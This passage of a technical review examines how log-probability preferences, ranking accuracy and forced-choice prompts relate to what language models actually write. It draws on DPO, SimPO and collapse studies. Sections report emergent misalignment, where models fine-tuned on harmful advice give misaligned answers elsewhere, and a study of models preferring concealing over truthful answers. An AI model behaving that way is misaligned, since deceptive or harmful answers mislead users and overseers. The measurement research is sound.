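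Researchers can also run multiple comparisons without noticing. Summing or averaging the token log-probabilities, with or without the end token, gives four versions of every result, and saving a model at ten points in training gives ten chances to find a favorable result. Choosing the score and the checkpoint before looking at the results avoids the problem. Otherwise, the report should include results for every score and checkpoint.

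### What to report

For the 500 pairs above, assuming they came from 50 templates with a within-template correlation of 0.1, the main figures would be:

| Figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Preference rate before training | 52.0% (Wilson interval 47.6 to 56.3) |
| Preference rate after training | 56.0% (Wilson interval 51.6 to 60.3) |
| Flips | 45 towards the target, 25 away |
| Pairs with no flip | 235 with the target first, 195 with the alternative first |
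| Change in the rate, treating pairs as independent | +4.0 points (0.7 to 7.3) |
| Change in the rate, allowing for templates | +4.0 points (-0.5 to 8.5) |

The Wilson intervals in the table also treat the pairs as independent, so they would need widening if rankings within a template were correlated.

The report should include the distribution of margins before and after training as well as the mean. A histogram or the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles would show how many pairs were close enough to zero to flip and whether a few extreme pairs account for most of the average. The mean margin shift should be given with its confidence interval, scoring rule and unit, since 0.15 nats per token and 0.15 nats per response differ greatly. If there were several training runs, the report should give the change for each seed. It should also include the number of pairs that flip when the unchanged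 model is run again.

The most useful data to publish are the scores of every response under both models. For 500 pairs of responses, that is only 2,000 numbers. With these scores and the prompt or template for each pair, readers can rebuild the flip table and compute clustered intervals themselves. Such data are rarely available in the neighbouring field of model compression. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found that none came with item-level results for the tests it relied on.

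## Whether the ranking predicts what the model writes

Even a precisely measured preference rate describes only how the model ranks the fixed pairs, not the text it writes for users. If the model would almost never write either response in a pair, training can change how it ranks them without changing its answers. Training can also improve the ranking while making the answers worse.

### Why a fixed pair can mislead

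For one prompt, a model's win rate against a baseline model is

$$W = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, w(y)$$

where $w(y)$ is the probability that a judge prefers response $y$ to the baseline's response. Each response counts in proportion to how often the model writes it. In a preference rate every pair counts equally, however improbable both responses are. An invented case shows the difference:

| Response | $w(y)$ | Probability before training | Probability after |
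|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Alternative | 0.3 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| All other good answers | 0.7 | 0.595 | 0.395 |
| All other poor answers | 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.600 |

The ranking changes from wrong to right, and the target becomes four times as probable. The win rate still falls from 49.9% to 40.0%, because probability moved from good answers to poor ones outside the pair. The two fixed responses account for only 0.5% of what the model writes, so moving all of that probability from the alternative to the target would add at most 0.25 percentage points to the win rate. For chat responses of ordinary length, the direct effect of such a shift is far too small to measure. The ranking can therefore predict the win rate only if the weight changes that favour the target over the alternative also generally favour better answers over worse ones.

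*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) turned this into a proof. It sets two requirements for a measure of a generative model. First, when the model and its competitor each always write one fixed response, the measure must rise with the probability that raters prefer the model's. Second, the measure must weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. Only the win rate and variants that first apply an increasing function to each preference probability meet both requirements. Ranking accuracy fails the second. This is a good reason not to use ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, which Chen and colleagues don't recommend either, but it doesn't show how closely ranking accuracy and win rate agree in practice.

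Teacher forcing adds to the gap, because the model never has to recover from its own earlier choices. *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026) reports an extreme example, in which a model was fine-tuned on short answers to questions about medical images. On 4,918 training questions, the average score of the correct answer improved from -4.37 to -0.38 nats per token, but the share of generated answers that matched it exactly fell from 56.57% to 2.34%. The model had stopped ending its answers, a failure that a score without the end token would miss. It wrote comma-separated lists for 97.25% of the questions, and the first item was exactly right in 71.88% of cases.

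The mismatch can also come from the way researchers assess the generated text. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) compared four models by the likelihood they assigned to human-written responses and by how closely their output overlapped with those responses. Two of the models differed clearly in likelihood but not in overlap. With only one reference response per question, a good answer that is worded differently gets a low overlap score, so the overlap scores may have hidden a real difference between the two models.

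### Ranking accuracy and win rate during DPO

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested the relationship on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained as in their flip experiment, over one pass of DPO. They measured ranking accuracy, the distance of the weights from their starting values, and the win rate against the reference model at a series of checkpoints. GPT-4 judged the win rate using responses to 500 prompts from the training set.

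Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the weights had moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling too, so a developer watching only the loss and the ranking would have seen no reason to stop training. Chen and colleagues speculate that increasing the margin too much damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

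They then compared the two measures across the nine models they had trained with a scaled reference margin. With $k$ as the scaling factor, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - k\,m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

Here, too, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together near the starting weights and diverged farther away. When $k$ was 1.25 or higher, they moved in the same direction.

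A large $k$ keeps a model near its starting point, but it also changes which pairs training emphasises. With $k = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly by 10 nats starts with a loss of 0.313, and the loss must fall to 0.127 before the ranking becomes correct. A pair it ranks correctly by 10 nats starts at 1.313, so training pushes harder on the pair that was already right. The nine models therefore differ in which pairs training emphasised as well as in how far they moved.

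This experiment used one model size, one dataset and one judge. Chen and colleagues measured how far the model's weights had moved from the start, and two models equally far from the start in weights may write quite different text. Deng and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that ranking accuracy predicts performance within a certain range of KL divergence. That is a reasonable reading of the trend, but Chen and colleagues did not measure KL divergence in this experiment.

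Evidence on KL divergence comes from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a method with a hinge loss, each at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved away from the reference model, the win rate rose and then fell. With a weak constraint, most runs did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The results fit a curve of the form

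$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

which peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The constants $a$ and $b$ have to be estimated from win rates, so the formula cannot tell a developer in advance where to stop. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

Rafailov and colleagues also compared win rates with reward accuracy and found little or no correlation for DPO and the hinge loss. They found a weak positive correlation for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The correlation disappeared among models of the same size.

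A model that writes well can even have low accuracy on fixed pairs. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compared offline training, which uses a fixed set of pairs, with online training, in which the model keeps writing new pairs to be labeled. The models had 770 million parameters, and a separate 11-billion-parameter preference model labeled the new pairs in place of human raters. Offline training raised reward accuracy on the fixed pairs to between 60% and 70%. Online training left it at about 50% or slightly below, yet produced models with higher win rates. The online models were being trained to rank their own current responses, which became less and less like the fixed pairs.

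In some results, better ranking goes with better responses. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports that training on ranked lists of responses brought models' rankings closer to the intended order, and that the methods with the strongest ranking gains also did best on AlpacaEval. This fits the early phase that Chen and colleagues observed, in which both measures improve. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), however, compared runs and found that the models with the largest margins did not write the best responses.

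### Near-perfect ranking beside unusable text

In October 2026, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues showed in *ECHO* how much a model's ranking of responses can differ from what it writes. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four responses about driving situations, ordered by how severe the physical consequences would be. Their loss compares average scores and has no reference model. For a pair of responses, it is SimPO without the target margin.

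On 600 unseen lists, the trained model gave the best response the highest score 99.5% of the time and ordered more than 94% of all pairs correctly. But 96% of the samples it generated were degenerate, mostly repeating the token "textt", which the original model had ranked among the least likely in its vocabulary.

The cause was a shift in the hidden embeddings from which the model computes its logits. Li and colleagues compared the embeddings $h_t$ of the trained model with those of the original at each position of a response, and averaged the differences:

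$$\bar b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(h_t - h_t^{\mathrm{base}}\big)$$

They averaged this again over many responses and called the result the common-mode offset. It was nearly the same across prompts and for preferred and rejected responses. Adding one vector to every hidden embedding changes a given token's logit by the same amount at every position, so a token whose logit rises enough becomes the most likely next token everywhere.

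Suppose a rare token starts 20 nats below the model's top choice and the offset raises it to 15 nats above. The rare token then has almost all the probability, and every ordinary token loses about 15 nats of log-probability. If a target and an alternative had average scores of -1.0 and -1.3, they now have about -16.0 and -16.3. The margin is still 0.3, so a loss that depends only on the margin barely changes.

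Li and colleagues measured this effect by adding the offset alone to the original models. In the four collapsing runs they checked, the offset lowered both scores by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the margin by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats in an average list. Further tests support the claim that the offset causes the collapse. Adding it to an untrained copy of the model made the rare token dominate the output, whereas adding random vectors of the same length did not. Subtracting half of the offset's effect from the collapsed model's logits reduced degenerate samples from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. The model then wrote normal text, but not in the answer format that training was supposed to teach.

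The training was repeated on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 collapsed within six times the standard amount of training. Twelve of these concentrated on a single token. The other two, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B, cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". Llama-3.2-3B stayed nearly as fluent as before at six times the standard amount, although the log-probability of its rejected responses fell by more than 30 nats per token. The remaining two models got at most three times the standard amount, so they might have collapsed with more training.

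### Why standard DPO stayed healthy

The loss in these experiments keeps a substantial gradient until the margin is very large. The gradient of a logistic loss never reaches zero, but its weight falls to about 1% of its value at a zero margin once $\beta$ times the margin reaches 5. With scores averaged over tokens and $\beta = 0.12$, that takes a margin of 42 nats per token. Standard DPO uses summed scores, so for a typical response of 182 tokens and $\beta = 0.1$, the same drop takes a margin shift of $5/(0.1 \times 182)$, or about 0.3 nats per token.

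Li and colleagues compared the methods on UltraFeedback pairs. In the table, accuracy is the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly by average score. The win rate is the share of 300 prompts on which a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, preferred the trained model's response to that of the model it started from. "Long" means three times the standard amount of training:

| Training | Pressure fades at (nats per token) | Accuracy (%) | Degenerate samples (%) | Win rate (%) |
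|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, average-score ranking loss | 42 | 68 | 99 | 25 |
| Llama-2-7B, SimPO | 2.4 | 67 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Llama-2-7B, SimPO on all weights, long | 2.4 | 76 | 80 | 7 |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 0.3 | 63 | 3 | 68 |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO, long | 0.3 | 64 | 1 | 66 |
| Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning, SimPO | 3.0 | 67 | 1.3 | 63 |
| Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning, SimPO, long | 3.0 | 75 | 0 | 34 |

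Llama-2-7B was 60% accurate before training. DPO raised its accuracy only slightly, but the DPO-trained model won about two-thirds of the comparisons, even with the longer training. Li and colleagues attribute DPO's resistance to collapse to the smaller margin it requires. The reference model in the DPO loss does not explain it, because the model trained with the average-score loss still collapsed when they added a reference model to that loss.

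Counting repeated phrases misses some bad text, as the second row shows. SimPO's samples on Llama-2 were rarely repetitive, but many were strings of unrelated words, and the reward model scored the original model's response higher on 93% of prompts. Adding only the SimPO offset to the original model did not reproduce this damage, so the offset explains the collapse onto one token but not every way the text got worse.

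The last two rows are the most relevant to ordinary practice because they use SimPO's published settings and a public model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy was 62% before training, 67% after the standard amount of training, and 75% after three times as much. Between those last two points, the win rate fell from 63% to 34%. Ranking and generation improved together at first, but then generation got worse while ranking kept improving, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues two years earlier.

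Across 17 training runs of Llama-2 on UltraFeedback, the rank correlation between accuracy and win rate was -0.78, or -0.79 with a second reward model as the judge. These runs all start from one base model and are separate from the 17 base models in the collapse test. Their accuracies were modest, from 63% to 76%, so the near-perfect ranking comes only from the driving data.

The correlation depends heavily on five runs, three with DPO and two with a strong supervised term, which had accuracies of 63% to 64% and win rates of 64% to 68%. Without them, the correlation computed from the published figures is only about -0.4, which could easily be chance with 12 runs. The result is good evidence that higher ranking accuracy does not guarantee better text, but it only weakly supports the claim that each gain in accuracy makes the text worse.

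The study has other limits. Most runs started from base models without supervised fine-tuning, which developers normally do first. Li and colleagues repeated only their main settings with two more seeds and ran the others once. They used only two datasets, and reward models judged one response per prompt. These limits don't weaken the central example, in which a model ranked unseen responses almost perfectly but could not write a usable one.

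### Misaligned answers from three Qwen models

What a model writes can also change a great deal while its ranking of most fixed pairs still looks reassuring. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on harmful examples in one narrow area to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied it in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. They used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference pairs.

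For each of 69 prompts they had a misaligned response, which is the target here, and an aligned alternative. They compared average scores before and after fine-tuning on 50 of these pairs. On nine others, they compared scores after fine-tuning and also had each model write 16 answers per prompt. An automated judge counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but scored low for alignment:

| | Medical | Finance | Sports |
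|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the margin moved towards the misaligned response, of 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| Mean margin shift on these pairs (nats per token) | 0.448 | 0.470 | 0.412 |
| Mean margin after training on the nine test pairs | -0.009 | 0.013 | -0.022 |
| Test pairs with the misaligned response ranked first, of 9 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Generated answers judged misaligned on the same nine prompts | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |

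The reward accuracy in the first row is 98% to 100%, but Haseeb and Tahir do not report the original model's margins or how many pairs flipped, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning reversed the model's preference on almost every pair. Each fine-tuned model still ranked the aligned response first on most test pairs. The mean margins are close to zero largely because of a single prompt, on which all three models favoured the misaligned response by 0.50 to 0.62 nats per token. Without that prompt, the means would be between -0.06 and -0.09.

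An average margin near zero can still reflect a large difference in probability between two responses. If both had 100 tokens, an average margin of -0.05 per token would make the exact aligned text about 150 times as probable as the exact misaligned one. A margin near zero therefore doesn't mean an even chance of either kind of answer, although that reading would match the generation results. A model with a margin of -0.05 could still write misaligned answers half the time.

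The size of the margin may carry more information than its sign. In one test, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of three attention heads, small components of the network, with their output in the original model. The mean margins fell to -0.066, -0.107 and -0.122, but the number of test pairs in which the misaligned response ranked first hardly changed, from 4, 3 and 3 to 4, 2 and 2. In another test, they replaced five heads in each model, including those three, and the share of misaligned answers fell to 22.9%, 12.5% and 11.1%. The medical model changed least in both mean margin and share of misaligned answers. This suggests that the margin reflected something relevant to generation that the ranking mostly missed, although three models and two different interventions are limited evidence.

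The medical model also wrote both responses in every pair, and the researchers selected them for alignment, coherence and meaning. The pairs are therefore fairly plausible text for that model, but their wording may favour it. The finance and sports models were scored on another model's phrasing, and their margins still shifted by similar amounts, so the medical model's style is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

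*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports the before-and-after rates that the Qwen study lacks. It used 799 response pairs written by Claude, covering eight subjects from careers to home safety, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards harmful medical or financial advice. By average score, the harmful response ranked first in 25% of pairs before training. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 54% with the medical data and 56% with the financial data, and DPO raised it to 67% and 71%. In Qwen3-8B, no version ranked the harmful response first in more than 49% of pairs in any subject. Training can therefore cause substantial net flipping, but this depends on the model. The paper cautions that the model is "never asked to express" this comparison, so the rates don't show how often either model would give harmful advice.

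### When the ranking is informative

The ranking best predicts what the model writes when the two responses are short, complete answers that together account for most of what it would write, and the scores include the end token. With longer responses, the link between the ranking and what the model writes is indirect, but two conditions make it more trustworthy.

One condition for the ranking to predict what the model writes is that the model would plausibly write both responses. A researcher can check this by sampling, for example, 20 responses to the same prompt and comparing their average token scores with those of the fixed pair. If the samples score between -0.4 and -0.9 nats per token, a fixed response at -0.7 is ordinary text for that model and one at -3.0 is not. The researcher should also check the lowest token scores, because a response can have a good average despite an improbable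 opening. Even when both responses are plausible, the ranking may not predict what the model writes. In the comparison of online and offline training, no model could classify pairs of its own samples significantly better than chance, including the models that wrote well.

The other condition is that training has not moved the model far from the reference model. The usual measure of this distance is the KL divergence, but no single value is safe for every model. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest deteriorated less, particularly under IPO. A developer has to find the point where quality starts to fall for each model by judging generated text at several checkpoints.

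The preferred response's own log-probability can help choose those checkpoints. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tested 16 DPO configurations of an agent that handles customer requests. Whether the correct response had gained probability over the reference model predicted performance better than the margin or the accuracy did. A loss of probability is a warning sign, but it does not always mean worse performance. In the summarization experiments, win rates at first improved as the preferred responses became less probable, and fell only after the decline passed a certain point.

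## Log-probability compared with asking the model to choose

Judging generated text takes many samples and a reliable judge, so researchers often use a forced choice instead, showing the model both responses and asking which is better. The model then has to pick between two responses it sees together, which it doesn't have to do when it writes a reply or when a researcher scores a fixed one.

### How to ask

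The prompt contains the user's request, two responses labelled A and B, and a question such as "Which response is better?" The quickest way to get an answer is to read the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, which takes one forward pass and no sampling. If "A" has a probability of 0.45 and "B" has 0.15, dividing by their total gives a 75% preference for A. This figure leaves out the other 0.40, which may belong to openings such as "Both" or "Sure".

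Alternatively, the model can write its answer. It can then explain its choice, declare a tie or refuse, but the evaluator has to work out which option it chose. Software that searches the text for an option's letter often gets this wrong.

A researcher can also sample the answer many times and count how often the model chooses each option. This shows how divided the model is, but adds sampling noise. If a model chooses A 60% of the time, 20 samples have a 13% chance of favouring B and a 12% chance of a tie. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes 2,400 samples. The counts also depend on the temperature and on any rule that discards unlikely tokens.

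Getting the same answers each time a prompt is repeated doesn't show that those answers reflect the model's own probabilities. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models to write down how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 airports, up to 20 times per prompt. The top choices soon stopped changing, but Llama models of different sizes gave the same top five in fewer than 13% of cases. The study tested whether the written figures were reproducible and did not compare them with the token probabilities.

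### Order and label bias

Models often favour whichever response comes first, or the label A itself. The usual control is to ask again with the responses swapped. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, average the two results:

$$\bar p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_{\mathrm{fwd}} + p_{\mathrm{rev}}\big)$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{fwd}}$ is the probability of choosing a given response when it is labelled A, and $p_{\mathrm{rev}}$ is the probability of choosing the same response when it is labelled B. Suppose the model's log-odds favour that response by 0.4 nats, but also favour whichever response is in position A by 2 nats. Then $p_{\mathrm{fwd}}$ is 0.92, $p_{\mathrm{rev}}$ is 0.17, and their average is 0.54. Without the position bias it would be 0.60, so the average has the right direction but understates the strength of the preference. Averaging the log-odds, 2.4 and -1.6, would recover the 0.4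 exactly, provided the bias is equally strong in both orders.

Recording only which response wins in each order would give one vote to each. Badshah and colleagues compared this voting method with averaging the probabilities, using four judge models on three sets of human preferences. In every combination of judge and dataset, averaging gave a better indication of which judgements were likely to be wrong. The probabilities from a single order can be badly overconfident. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model agreed with the human label on 73.1% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chat responses, but its probabilities differed from its accuracy by 24 points on average.

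Swapping the order of the responses leaves other biases in place. A model biased towards long or confident responses will favour them in either position. Because the first response is always called A, swapping also can't separate a bias towards the first position from a bias towards the letter A. Separating them requires more prompts, with the first response called B. The question's wording also still matters, since a model may answer "Which is better?" differently from "Which would you write?"

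### The older disagreements

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), Hu and Levy compared probabilities with prompted judgements in six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. In one test, they compared the probabilities a model gave to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They then showed the model both sentences, asked which was better English, and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", averaging over both orders of the sentences.

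In Hu and Levy's four experiments on word prediction, plausibility and grammar, direct probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The correlation between direct and prompted measurements weakened as the prompts became less like ordinary word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer a prompted question doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge. However, their tasks suited direct measurement, because token probabilities are themselves next-word predictions and grammatical sentences tend to be more probable than ungrammatical versions. Neither advantage necessarily applies to a choice between two chat responses.

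The option letter with the highest probability can also differ from the one the model chooses in its written answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, put 414 opinion questions to six chat models, each with the options in ten different orders. The two answers differed on 66.2% of questions for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 13.3% for the one with 70 billion. Part of the mismatch came from refusals, which a comparison of option letters can miss. The 7-billion-parameter model refused about half of the questions.

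They found the same problem on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, even when they asked for only a single letter:

| Model | Questions with different answers (%) | Accuracy of written answers (%) | Accuracy by first token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

For Mixtral, the first-token method and the written answers were nearly equally accurate, but they gave different answers to one question in eleven. The prompt's format also mattered. When Wang and colleagues included a sample answer reading "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama model, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

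These results are evidence against relying on the first token of a chat model's reply. They don't test the log-probability of a whole answer, for which Wang and colleagues called for separate studies. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) cites the mismatch as a reason to sum log-probabilities over complete candidate answers, which it makes equal in length. This avoids relying on one opening token, but researchers still need to check whether the model would write the highest-scoring candidate.

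### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

When a model reliably starts its reply with the label, the two methods give nearly the same results. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark on the morals of fables, compared the first generated token with the most probable label for Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o. Over three runs on 100 questions, the confidence intervals for accuracy overlapped. The results could differ only because of sampling, since at a temperature of zero the generated label is the most probable one.

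Reading probabilities usually gives steadier results than asking the model to choose. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling a model that it was, for example, a woman or a migrant changed its accuracy on 1,800 MMLU questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average standard deviation of accuracy was 0.020 using generated answers and 0.013 using the log-likelihoods of the four option letters. The lower figure means less noise, but the measure could still be biased.

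*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that the choice of scoring method changed accuracy by 2 to 3 points but did not change the main result. For Llama 3 8B, the correlation used to measure the bias went from -0.21 to -0.87 between two versions of the test with single-label scoring, and from -0.23 to -0.85 with full-answer scoring. A study of one strong effect may therefore reach the same conclusion with either method.

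The difference is much larger in the results of Sood and Savelka, who compared choosing an answer's letter with ranking the answers by log-probability. The table gives average accuracy on their five benchmarks before any fine-tuning, where guessing would score 35%:

| Qwen3 model | Choosing the letter (%) | Ranking the answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 40.7 | 51.8 |
| 1.7B | 68.8 | 59.2 |
| 8B | 82.6 | 68.5 |

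The smallest model did little better than chance when it had to choose a letter, although its ranking of the answers shows that it had some relevant knowledge. The larger models did better with letters, probably because they could compare all the options in the prompt, which is impossible when a researcher scores each answer separately.

Training can widen the gap between the two methods. Sood and Savelka fine-tuned the models to produce the correct letter, then used the same models to rank the answer texts. On HellaSwag, the 4-billion-parameter model chose the right letter for 93.90% of questions but ranked the right ending first for only 68.29%. On WinoGrande, training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 61.01% to 89.25% when it chose letters, but only from 65.42% to 69.89% when it ranked the answers. The scoring rules before and after training may have differed slightly,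 but the rule makes little difference on WinoGrande.

A model that chooses well between written replies may still write a poor one. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gave eight models a user's stored preference, a request, and one of two situations. The preference should guide the reply in only one of them. The models were right in both situations for 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs when they selected from four replies, and for 3.6% to 18.3% when they wrote their own.

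Lu and colleagues warn that these two ranges are not directly comparable, because the tasks have different scoring rules and the writing results exclude replies that hedged. Their matched check, limited to pairs where a model had selected correctly both times, is better evidence. When writing, the models still followed the preference in both situations in 71.8% to 92.2% of the pairs they wrote. For example, one user drank only hand-poured coffee but had credit only for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 selected the reply recommending the urn, but when writing its own answer it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee elsewhere later. The list of replies may have helped by showing that setting the preference aside was an option. Because the models named their selections, the experiment compares two kinds of output and provides no direct evidence about log-probabilities.

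### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its final answer. If a researcher scores a response directly after the prompt, the model predicts it without the reasoning that would normally come first. Some models let users switch the reasoning off, as Sood and Savelka did with Qwen3, but the result then describes the model only in that mode.

The probability of a final answer $y$ is an average over all the chains $r$ the model might write:

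$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid r, x)$$

Suppose 70% of a model's reasoning chains lead it to choose A with probability 0.95, and the other 30% lead it to choose A with probability 0.05. Overall, it chooses A 68% of the time. A researcher who samples one chain and reads the label probabilities will report either 95% or 5%. Either figure correctly measures the preference given the sampled chain. *PiCSAR* (2025) separates the same two factors to pick the best of several chains, adding the log-probability of each chain to that of the answer given the chain.

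Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that one chain of thought is too small a sample for studying a reasoning model, so they resample the text from chosen points onwards. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) samples 50 continuations at each reasoning step and counts how many reach the same final answer. With 50 samples, a share near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) also samples continuations, to track how the likely answers change as the reasoning proceeds.

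Researchers can combine sampling with scoring by generating many chains and scoring both fixed responses after each. For short answers, they should average the probabilities. In the example above, averaging the log-odds would give 76% for A instead of 68%. For long responses, a few chains can dominate an average of probabilities. If one chain contains much of the target's wording and raises the target's score by 20 nats, it counts about 500 million times as much as an ordinary chain. The mean margin is more stable, but it describes how the two texts compare after a typical chain, not how often the model would write either.

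The reasoning chain may also state the answer before the preference is measured. This happened in about 87% of chains when Shkolnikov let two models reason before choosing between truthful and concealing answers, so the measurement partly tested whether the model would agree with itself. Shkolnikov therefore cut each chain before the first sentence that committed to an answer. Without reasoning, prompts that supplied a strategy of concealment raised the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma 4 and 24 in Qwen 3.6, compared with prompts that supplied only a motive. After the shortened chains, the increases were about 36 and 29 points. Scoring without reasoning gave the right direction, but it overstated the effect in Gemma 4 and understated it in Qwen 3.6.

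Measuring a change over the course of training is harder still, because training can alter both the chains and how the model responds to a given chain. Using the same chains before and after training isolates the second effect, but some of those chains may be improbable for one of the two models.

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, avoided token probabilities when testing eight reasoning models, because most of the models' developers did not make them available and because probabilities read before the reasoning may not reflect the final answers. They instead asked each model to rate how likely one event was to follow from another, and repeated each of 210 questions 30 times. The models' ratings almost never varied as much as those of different people.

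### Access to token probabilities

Scoring a fixed response requires the log-probability of every token in text the researcher supplies. Hu and Levy reported in 2023 that OpenAI's service had just stopped providing this for arbitrary tokens with GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Many services that still return log-probabilities do so only for the text the model generates and a few alternatives at each position. For GPT-4o, *MORABLES* could get log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, which in practice always included the answer labels. Such a list is enough for a forced choice between A and B, but it would often omit an unlikely word in a fixed response.

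Access to log-probabilities is more limited for reasoning models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user wrote that they had been unavailable for OpenAI's reasoning models since o1-preview. Later posts report that access has partly returned. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user could get log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, but not when also requiring the output to follow a fixed data format. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user obtained the top 20 tokens from GPT-5.4 with reasoning off but had trouble with GPT-5.4 mini. These are users' reports about particular models, and the rules have changed several times, so researchers should test the exact model and settings before designing a study that depends on log-probabilities.

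Open-weight models don't have this restriction, because researchers can run them locally and read every logit. As a result, some comparisons use different measures for different models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), for example, ranks the answers by log-likelihood for open-weight models but asks closed models to write their choice. In Sood and Savelka's results, switching between ranking and choosing changed one 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 14 points, so a gap of that size between an open and a closed model might come entirely from the measure.

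### Whether one of the measures is wrong

Hu and Levy suggest that string probabilities show a model's competence, and its answers to prompts show its performance. Linguists use these terms for what a speaker knows and what the speaker does in a particular situation. On this view, a model may answer a forced choice poorly because it fails to report a preference that its probabilities reveal. Shkolnikov goes further and treats the order of the scores as the preference itself, since sampling can produce an answer that the model ranked lower. The sampling rules left a false answer possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, including some where the model ranked the truthful answer first. A false answer therefore doesn't prove that the model preferred it, and the absence of false answers may reflect only the sampling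 rules.

A model's written answer can also fail to show its leaning toward a different answer. Fan and colleagues looked at cases in which a model had corrected an answer from its earlier reasoning. When they removed the evidence for the correct answer from its new reasoning, the model gave the old answer 69% of the time, compared with 7% for models that had never seen the old reasoning.

The opposite view is that a model's preference should be judged by the answers users receive. Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should inspect the written answer directly, because the first token misrepresents how chat models behave. A false answer that appears one time in five matters to the people who read it, even if the model always gives the truthful answer a higher score. The case for treating the scores as the real preference is even weaker for long responses, because the model would almost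 never write either of the texts being compared.

Both views are partly right, because the two methods measure different things. If a label's probability is supposed to predict the label the model writes, it is wrong when the two differ, as they often did for Llama 2. But a model can be more likely to continue a text with one response and still choose the other when shown both, and both measurements can be correct. For example, the trained WinoGrande model had learned to pick the letter of the right option, although the option itself had barely become more likely to rank first.
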